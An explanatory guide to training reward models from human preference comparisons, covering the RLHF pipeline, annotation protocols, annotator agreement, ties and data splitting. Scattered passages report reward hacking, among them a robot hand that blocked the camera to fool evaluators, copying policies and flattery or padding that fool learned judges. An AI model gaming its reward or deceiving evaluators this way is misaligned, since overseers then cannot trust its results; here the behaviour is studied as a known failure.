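# Building reward models from human preferences: comparison data, output heads and low-rank fine-tuning

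## What a reward model does and what it is made of

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers fit it to human judgements, usually of the form "this answer is better than that one", then use its scores in place of a human judge's to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more common. The system being trained is called the policy, which in RLHF for language models is the language model that will become the assistant.

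### Why learn a reward at all

Some tasks have a reward that fits in a line of code, such as the score in a video game, but answering people's questions does not. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. Most people could say which reply they would rather receive, but nobody has a formula for choosing it.

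A formula that approximates human judgement can still be a poor training target. Summarisation researchers long relied on ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) optimised summaries for ROUGE and, separately, for a learned reward, and people preferred the summaries optimised for the learned reward.

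People can't score every response during training because there are far too many. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained their policy on two million responses in a run. At thirty seconds each, judging them all would take one person about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. The researchers collected between 5,000 and 60,000 human labels, depending on the task, fitted a reward model to them, and used it to score everything else. This assumes that a network fitted to a small sample of judgements will give sensible scores to responses that no person has judged.

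### The pipeline in order

The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues' *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used it to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, into a family of assistants named InstructGPT.

A reward model starts from a pretrained language model. A language model handles text as tokens, which are typically words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, and repeating that step produces a text. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of writing, which makes the model good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. For example, Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation began with George W. Bush, then moved on to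 the governor of Florida, federal money for faith-based organisations and finally the calendar properties of the year 2009.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in InstructGPT's training set), and the developers continue the pretrained model's next-token training on those answers. The model then responds to prompts with answers, though their quality varies a good deal.

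Next, the developers sample several responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. Each judgement between two responses is called a comparison, and the preferred response is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which speeds up collection because a ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons.

To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained or fine-tuned language model, modify it to output a score, and train it on those pairs to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, in the network) even for a policy with 175 billion, because reward models as large as the policy were less stable to train and required much more computation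 in the next stage.

In the last stage, policy training, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT's policies trained this way on 256,000 responses to about 31,000 distinct prompts. The training set for this stage contained no human labels.

The algorithm maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied, so that it does not collapse onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses similar to those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are somewhat reliable. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged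 only the style of a passage, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. A penalty that is too weak will probably lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Developers can then repeat the cycle, with fresh comparisons drawn from the improved policy.

### Inside the network

A pretrained language model consists of a stack of layers, called the backbone, and one small layer on top, called the output head. At each token, the backbone computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers that encodes that token and the text before it. In an ordinary language model, the output head turns the hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

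To make a reward model, developers usually replace the language model's output head with a new one. This is commonly a scalar head, which returns one unbounded number, the reward. A scalar head has only one weight for each number in the hidden state, so nearly everything the reward model can detect about a response, such as bad grammar or a rude tone, has to come from the backbone. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model. A few tens of thousands of comparisons are too few to teach a network English, but they may be enough to train a model that already handles English to separate better answers from worse ones.

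Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the data. A reward model's loss is high when the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. Software computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. Each training step then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. After thousands of examples, the scores mostly agree with the human choices.

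Developers must also decide which weights to train. Full fine-tuning trains all of them, including the backbone. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small number of others. Its best-known form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a correction to the frozen weight matrices. The correction for each task is held in a set of small matrices called an adapter. Adapters take up little storage, and several can share one frozen backbone.

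### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Researchers had learned rewards from human preferences for years before 2017, mostly on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. At the same time, they trained the policy against the latest version of the reward model.

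With 700 human judgements per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 judgements each, it did as well as or better than training on the true game score in some games and fell well short in others. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time, and that a reward function the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier backflip.

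The same work found two problems that the method still has. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model became unreliable once the policy's behaviour had changed. In Pong, one policy trained this way avoided losing points without trying to score any, and played endless identical rallies.

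Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. After training on 5,000 human choices, the model continued passages in a given style well enough that people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 labels, the policies had become what the researchers call "smart copiers", which took whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers liked the results, possibly because some of them checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and the reward model learned this shortcut along with their other preferences.

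A year later, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers, and released a set of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries of Reddit posts from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples. Some of the advantage came from length, since the policies trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for this.

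In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, their labellers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. ChatGPT appeared later that year and made RLHF widely known.

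### Learned rewards and checkable rewards in 2025 and 2026

Since then, much of the field has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward comes from a program that checks whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one, or whether code passes its tests. Lambert traces the name to work on Tülu 3, an open family of models, in the autumn of 2024. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous soon afterwards by learning long chains of reasoning from rules that checked the format and correctness of its answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents.

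A test suite can have gaps, but it doesn't reward flattery or padding. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists both among the ways to fool a learned judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of work up to April 2025, concludes that RLHF suits broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness but is a poor fit for multi-step reasoning.

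No program can check whether a reply to the panicking user was kind or well judged, so developers still need another source of reward for such tasks. Lambert describes preference training as one of three parts of current practice, between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, and says it mostly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Some developers now skip the separate reward model at this stage and train the policy directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimisation.

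Others combine the two kinds of reward. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses by whether they are correct and uses a learned preference score only to break ties. Another option is a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. A language model marks the response on each criterion, and the marks are added up to give the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends heavily on the quality of the model doing the marking. Rubrics therefore still require a good judge. Learned preference rewards are no longer the main source of progress in reasoning, but most of the alternatives for open-ended work contain a learned judge of some kind.

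### A team with 20,000 comparisons

Suppose a small team wants to build a reward model for a general-purpose assistant. The team has 20,000 comparisons and an open language model with about 8 billion parameters. The model's backbone has 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096, so each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers and a scalar head would have 4,096 weights.

The project is realistic, but the team has relatively little data. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards for open-ended tasks, used a Llama model of the same size with 40,500 comparisons, about twice as many as the team's 20,000. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so the team's labels hold at most 2.5 kilobytes in total, which a model with 8 billion weights could memorise. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for 33,000 prompts, and their reward model still overfit quickly when they trained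 on the data more than once.

The team has to decide:

- whose judgements to collect, on which prompts, and between responses from which models;
- what to do about ties, contradictory labels and near-duplicate prompts, and how many comparisons to hold back for testing;
- whether to start from the raw pretrained model, a version that already follows instructions, or a reward model that someone else has trained;
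- what the network should output: one number from a scalar head, probabilities for a fixed set of labels from a classification head, or a judgement in the model's own words, which makes it a generative reward model;
- which loss to train it with;
- whether to fine-tune all 8 billion weights or only a LoRA adapter, and, with an adapter, what rank to give it, since the rank sets how many weights the adapter has;
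- which tests to trust beyond pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score;
- how hard to train the policy against the finished model, and when to stop and collect new comparisons.

Several of these choices constrain one another. For instance, a generative reward model keeps the original output head, which changes the loss and the compute needed for each score. If every comparison involves responses from one early model, the reward model may score that model's responses accurately but misjudge those of a policy that has since learned to write differently.

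## Collecting comparisons from people

Before collecting comparisons, the team has to choose prompts, generate responses, write instructions and find annotators to judge the responses.

### Prompts and responses

The prompts should resemble what users will ask the finished assistant. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers trying out early InstructGPT models, using at most 200 from each customer. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering, which public datasets favoured because the answers are easy to mark.

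A team with no users yet can take prompts from public logs of chatbot conversations. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, sampled such logs by topic, complexity and language to build NVIDIA's dataset of 40,476 judged pairs. Annotators can also write the prompts themselves. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with Anthropic's models about anything they liked. At each turn the crowdworker picked one of two responses to continue with, so each conversation gave several comparisons, typically about four.

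*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons of websites built by pairs of anonymous models. The user who asked for the site cast each vote, so the voter knew what the prompt meant, whereas OpenAI's labellers had to guess. The paper's filters keep only votes from users who spent between one and ten minutes trying the sites.

Pairs of very different responses are easy to judge. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, the best labellers agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one. The weakest labellers agreed with them about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained policy. But a reward model trained only on easy pairs may not learn the finer distinctions needed later to score many similar responses from one policy.

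For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used 17 models with between 2 billion and 340 billion parameters, and always paired responses from different models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out that responses sampled in the ordinary way tend to resemble one another, so people with different tastes can't express those differences by choosing between them. Its dataset, Community Alignment, therefore contains responses to each prompt that were sampled to differ from one another.

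### One batch or several rounds

Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness data in stages. The first 44,000 comparisons used a 52-billion-parameter model that had not been trained with RLHF. Another 52,000 used a system that typically generated 16 responses and kept the one an early reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 came from a period of about five weeks in which the researchers retrained the reward model and policy roughly weekly and gave each new policy to the crowdworkers.

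Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly rounds, and the new data contained more high-quality responses. The pool of crowdworkers had changed during the rounds, and probably improved, which complicates the comparison. A controlled experiment on datasets of equal size supported the result.

According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a reward model trained only on the first model's mostly mediocre responses tends to be inaccurate at high scores. The survey also describes repeated rounds of collection as slow and expensive.

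Annotators' standards may drift between rounds. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a baseline model's summary and a human-written one in most batches, and checked that the baseline's win rate stayed steady. The team with 20,000 comparisons could reasonably use about 14,000 on responses from existing models and save 6,000 for responses from the first trained policy.

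### What to ask for

Annotators could give each response a mark out of five instead of comparing two. This reveals when both responses are bad and allows comparisons across prompts, but people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, annotators' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave the lowest or highest mark 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Individual annotators' rankings were closer to the group consensus when built from pairwise choices (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when built from marks (0.71 to 0.87).

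*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of NVIDIA's larger dataset, collected both marks and preferences for chat responses from the same annotators. The preferences mostly followed the difference in marks, with a correlation of 0.90, but annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness marks. In the researchers' early experiments, reward models trained on pairs derived from marks also performed comparatively poorly. A team that already has marks can collect direct comparisons for some of the same pairs and count how often the marks imply the same winner, as in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023).

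If annotators rank several responses at once, as OpenAI's labellers did, the resulting pairs aren't independent judgements, so the team should account for this when turning them into training data.

Most protocols also record how strong the preference is. HelpSteer2-Preference offers "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction, and an option to reject both responses as invalid. It has no option for a tie, because the researchers wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. People often choose a tie when they can. Ties make up 26% of the judgements in MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), after very long responses are removed. Uncertainty remains even when annotators must choose a side. In 22% of HelpSteer2-Preference's pairs, annotators picked opposite sides and their ratings averaged zero.

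Ratings of preference strength can be useful in training, for example as a margin in the loss, but annotators may not all mean the same thing by them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, judgements from the labelling company Scale AI clustered around "better", while those from another company, Translated, clustered near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their annotators differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier.

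The two responses should appear in random order. HelpSteer2-Preference's annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, or people may favour whatever they read last. Random order prevents the reward model from learning to favour one position for either reason.

Annotators for both NVIDIA datasets also give a reason for their choice, in one or two sentences for HelpSteer3-Preference. Reasons take time to write, but they help the team see whether someone chose a response because it was correct or because it had nicer headings.

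### Instructions and annotators

Stiennon and colleagues began by judging many pairs of summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. New labellers completed paid training, in which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

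During the main work, between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement. Labellers also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

Bai and colleagues deliberately did much less to guide and check their crowdworkers. They let them decide what "helpful" meant, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. They selected people by the quality of their writing rather than their labels. When they made this selection, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The crowdworkers' choices matched the researchers' only about 63% of the time. Although the instructions said that lying isn't helpful, the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't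 work.

Results from later reward models support the stricter approach. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that models built on Llama 3 70B and trained on Anthropic's data scored no higher than 60% on a benchmark of difficult chat comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. The same base model trained on HelpSteer2, which has only about 10,000 pairs, scored above 80%. HelpSteer2's responses also came from newer models, so careful annotation can't account for the whole difference.

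The wording of the question also matters. For its data on harmful requests, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the *more* harmful response. This steered conversations towards bad behaviour, and Bai and colleagues think it hindered training a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise others to ask mainly for the better response.

Annotators need relevant expertise to compare responses on specialist topics. HelpSteer3-Preference required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. For general prompts, a short test may be enough. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, tested 50 candidates on ten pairs with an obvious winner and required at least nine right answers. It hired 16 people and paid them $16 an hour.

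Once annotation begins, the team needs a way to catch careless annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a preference often has no true answer to check against, so an unusual choice may be sincere. Hidden test questions should therefore be pairs that any attentive person would judge the same way. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on generated video, made 5% of its pairs hidden checks and discarded all data from anyone who failed. Its annotators had first rated batches of 200 pairs and discussed their disagreements until their level of agreement stopped changing.

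### How often people agree

Even trained annotators disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs. The table also includes two other studies. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *TaP* (2025) checked 300 samples of automatically generated preference data.

| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
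|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries, trained labellers | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | General prompts, screened labellers | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | General prompts, unscreened labellers | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Open-ended chat, crowdworkers against researchers | about 63% |
| *HREF* | Instruction following, tested annotators | 67.0% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports, experts | 71.4% |
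| *TaP* | Mixed instructions | nearly 80% |

OpenAI's unscreened labellers agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did. OpenAI had screened for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful content, neither of which necessarily makes people agree.

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For the research reports, a closely related measure for several annotators gives (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.428. Kappa also lets researchers compare agreement across different formats. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers chose among four summaries and agreed 46% of the time, where chance agreement is 25%, so kappa is about 0.28.

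A published kappa may describe the data after cleaning. For HelpSteer2-Preference, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily was 0.489 on the raw judgements and 0.878 after outlying judgements and disputed pairs were removed. HelpSteer3-Preference's figure of 0.890 also comes after this kind of filtering, so it is a poor measure of how often the annotators originally agreed.

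### The ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict a single person's choice. Suppose that each pair has an answer most annotators would give, and that every annotator independently gives it with the same probability, *p*. Two annotators agree when both give the majority answer or both give the other one, so the agreement rate is

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which gives *p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

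With InstructGPT's agreement rate of 0.726, *p* is 0.836. A perfect model would always give the majority answer, so it would match a single annotator's label with probability *p*, or about 84% of the time. This is higher than the 73% agreement between two annotators because both annotators make errors, while the perfect model makes none.

The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption of one constant error rate. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 45% of pairs and opinion is evenly split on the other 55%. Two annotators would again agree about 73% of the time (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5), but no model could beat chance on the divided pairs, so the ceiling would also be about 73%. Mixtures of error and real disagreement fall in between, so an agreement rate of 73% is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 73% to 84%.

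OpenAI's reward models predicted their own labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, which may be close to the highest achievable accuracy or 11 points below it, depending on why labellers disagree. The study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound on accuracy, which is right only if labellers are evenly split on every disputed pair. If they instead made mistakes at the same rate on every pair, the bound would be about 83%.

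Extra labels on the same pairs can help distinguish error from divided opinion. If disagreement is mostly error, a majority vote of three people should be more reliable than one person's label, but if opinion is evenly divided, more votes won't help. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A constant error rate would have raised it to 78%, and an even split would have left it unchanged. Much of the disagreement in that project, which had a narrow task and labellers trained to one standard, therefore looks like error.

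They nevertheless collected only one label for most pairs, so that they could cover more pairs. The team could likewise use 17,500 of its judgements on separate pairs. The other 2,500 would provide five judgements on each of 500 pairs, enough to estimate the ceiling and make a more reliable test set.

### Why people disagree, and whose preferences count

In open-ended chat, annotators often disagree about which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs on which annotators had preferred opposite responses, which made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They sorted the causes into ten categories, and a pair could belong to several. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long.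 Formatting played a part in 20% of the MultiPref disagreements and 32% of those in HelpSteer2.

Unclear prompts accounted for another 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are sensible readings. Factual errors and similar faults appeared in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Assigning these categories takes some judgement, and the researchers agreed moderately with one another (kappa just under 0.6), but most of the disagreements were clearly not annotator mistakes.

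Reward models tend not to reflect disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

Since taste varies from person to person, a reward model given the judge's identity could in principle beat the ceiling, which is one argument for training separate adapters for different people. A model that returns one score for everybody will reflect whoever supplied the most labels. Of the 21 summarisation labellers who answered Stiennon and colleagues' survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the choice of labellers matters by training reward models on four groups and testing them on a fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the fifth. That's a small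 loss, but all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions.

The Community Alignment dataset draws on a wider population. About 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. A dataset like this shows how people's preferences differ, which one label per pair can't. Developers still have to choose whose preferences to follow, so they should decide whom their assistant is for before they recruit annotators.

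### Labels from language models

Language models can also judge pairs, and they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *HREF*, a model agreed with individual annotators 69.4% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 67.0% of the time. On some tasks, the model could consult a human-written answer, but the annotators could not. In *TaP*, agreement between people and language models ranged from about 80% to 90%.

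This doesn't make the model a better judge than a person, because by the ceiling calculation, anyone who reliably gave the typical answer would match individuals more often than individuals match one another. *TaP* also found that language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. They may well share their mistakes, in which case asking several models removes less error than asking several people. The models' known biases include favouring a response for its position and, in GPT-4's case, favouring its own writing.

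Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources of labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started with a reward model trained on a small set of good pairs, then added more pairs checked in different ways. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone checked the added pairs, and by 2.3 when people did. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled recovered 0.9 points.

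However, their human annotators had a lot of help. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. That gain means little, because the sets of pairs being compared already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines, code execution and language models. Several of the benchmarks test whether an answer is correct, so the main benefit probably came from checking facts rather than human taste.

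Wang and colleagues encouraged HelpSteer3-Preference annotators to search the web but banned them from using language models. A ban makes it easier to know whether a label records the annotator's preference or a model's, but allowing language models may help annotators catch more errors, particularly in code and mathematics.

Combining AI and human labels saves human effort for the pairs that need it. In Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues' *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on the results. GPT-4o's labels were most likely to be wrong where the reward model disagreed with them or barely agreed. The method flips the labels in the most extreme cases automatically, sends others to people, and trains a new reward model on the corrected data. Over several rounds, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on Anthropic's dataset, with people labelling 6% of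 the pairs, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summarisation data, with people labelling 7%. Accuracy improved far less when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

The final accuracies look too high. Agreement of 72% on the summarisation data implies a ceiling on accuracy of at most 83%, and the 63% agreement figure for Anthropic's crowdworkers suggests a ceiling nearer 76% if the researchers made mistakes as often as the crowdworkers did. The test labels were probably cleaner than ordinary single judgements. The mismatch casts doubt on the reported accuracies more than on the advantage of choosing pairs carefully.

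At three minutes per comparison and *HREF*'s rate of $16 an hour, 20,000 human judgements would take 1,000 hours and cost $16,000, before any fees or specialist pay. Having people judge only 6% of the pairs would cut this to 60 hours and $960. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so a current model should make fewer factual mistakes. Its judgements still can't establish what the team's own users prefer, and the team would need human labels on a random sample to find out how often the model gets those preferences wrong.

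## Turning raw judgements into training pairs

A reward model trains on records that each contain a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Raw judgements also include ties, rankings, repeated prompts and mistakes, which the team has to deal with before training.

### Duplicates and broken records

The first step is to delete exact copies and records with missing text. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues dropped any pair with an empty response, then any record whose conversation, chosen response and rejected response all matched another's. But if two annotators disagreed about the same pair, the chosen and rejected responses are swapped in one record, so the records don't match and both stay in. The team should match pairs in either order and combine the votes.

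Near-duplicate prompts need a looser test. Ouyang and colleagues looked for prompts that shared a long opening passage, which catches the same instructions resent with a different ending. They also removed personal information from the training prompts.

### Ties and weak preferences

OpenAI's labelling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties before training. The example code for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, does the same. If a quarter of the team's judgements were ties, as in MultiPref, dropping them would discard about 5,000 judgements.

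A tie suggests that the two responses should have similar scores. The simplest way to use it is to count it as half a win for each response, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes for chatbot leaderboards. In reward model training, this means setting the target probability to 0.5, which pulls the two scores together.

Two older statistical models give ties a probability of their own. Let Δ be response A's score minus response B's. The Bradley–Terry model has no ties and gives A a probability of σ(Δ) of winning, where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 requires a clearer difference before anyone wins:

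P(A wins) = σ(Δ − log θ), P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − log θ), and the remainder is the probability of a tie.

Davidson's 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths. Wins for A, wins for B and ties then occur in the proportions e^(Δ/2) : e^(−Δ/2) : ν.

The constants θ and ν set how common ties are. With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models give a one-in-three chance of a tie when the scores are equal. When A scores 2 points higher, Rao–Kupper gives A a 79% chance of winning, with 15% for a tie and 6% for B. Davidson gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Excluding ties, Davidson's odds match Bradley–Terry's (7.4 to 1 here), while Rao–Kupper's are more extreme (12.4 to 1). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both models to training a policy directly on comparisons.

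There isn't much evidence that preference models that account for ties help with human data. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports gains for reward models, but its experiments used no human-labelled ties. Dropping ties is reasonable when they are rare, and a target of 0.5 is an easy alternative when they are common.

If annotators had to choose a side, ties show up as weak preferences. Liu and colleagues found many pairs in which the user asked something vague and both responses requested clarification in slightly different words. Their annotators discarded a pair when they couldn't decide. If annotators recorded how strong each preference was, the team can train on those ratings of strength. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that this makes a reward model less confident about subtle differences.

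### From rankings and ratings to pairs

A ranking of *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, because each response can be paired with *K* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Four responses give 6 pairs, and nine give 36.

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence note declining a wedding invitation. Response A is brief and warm, B is polite but stiff, C is polite but gushing, and D accepts the invitation. The annotator puts A first, B and C joint second, and D last.

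| Pair | Judgement | What enters training |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A is better | chosen A, rejected B |
| A, C | A is better | chosen A, rejected C |
| A, D | A is better | chosen A, rejected D |
| B, C | tie | nothing, or a target of 0.5 |
| B, D | B is better | chosen B, rejected D |
| C, D | C is better | chosen C, rejected D |

The record yields five pairs if the team drops the tie. These carry less information than five independent judgements, because ranking A above B and B above D implies ranking A above D. A strict ranking of nine responses holds at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could hold. The pairs also repeat text. For example, D is the rejected response in three of the five.

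This caused trouble for Ouyang and colleagues. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each response could contribute to as many as eight separate updates. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses. Validation accuracy improved greatly. Training also became cheaper, because the network had to process each response only once, however many pairs it belonged to. Averaging has another benefit: without it, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons. (The Plackett–Luce loss avoids pairs altogether by fitting the whole ranking.)

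Developers usually convert ratings into pairs by labelling the higher-rated response "chosen". As Lambert notes, this discards the size of the gap, so a 5 against a 2 becomes the same as a 4 against a 3. Meta used the gap as a margin in the loss for Llama 2, but removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. Equal ratings don't reliably indicate a tie, because annotators often prefer one of two responses they have rated equally. The team should leave out equally rated pairs unless someone has compared the responses directly.

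Which model wrote the chosen response also matters. If the stronger of two models nearly always wins, the reward model can learn to recognise that model's style. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), whose reward model was trained on 82,000 pairs, counters this by adding pairs in which the stronger model wrote the bad response. One way to get a bad response from a strong model is to have it answer a slightly different question from the user's.

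### Splitting the data and checking for contamination

The team should assign whole prompts to the training, validation or test set. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs. If the team instead moved a random 10% of individual pairs into the test set, the chance that a test pair's other five pairs would all land there too is 1 in 100,000. Nearly every test pair would therefore share its prompt, and usually its responses, with the training data, and the measured accuracy would be too high.

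Ouyang and colleagues went further and split by customer, so that nobody's prompts appeared on both sides of the split. When several comparisons come from one chat, as in Anthropic's data, the whole chat has to stay on one side because later comparisons repeat the earlier turns.

The team's 500 pairs with five judgements each make a natural test set. With so few pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test set can't distinguish models that are nearly equal. The team should hold out about 1,000 more pairs for choosing settings, and not use the test set until the end.

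If the team wants to use public benchmarks, it has to check that the benchmark prompts aren't in its training data. Liu and colleagues removed records that shared any run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the flagged records were false alarms. They then searched for runs as short as five words, in responses as well as prompts, using a language model to dismiss stock phrases, and found no further contamination. Word matching can still miss a paraphrase or a translation.

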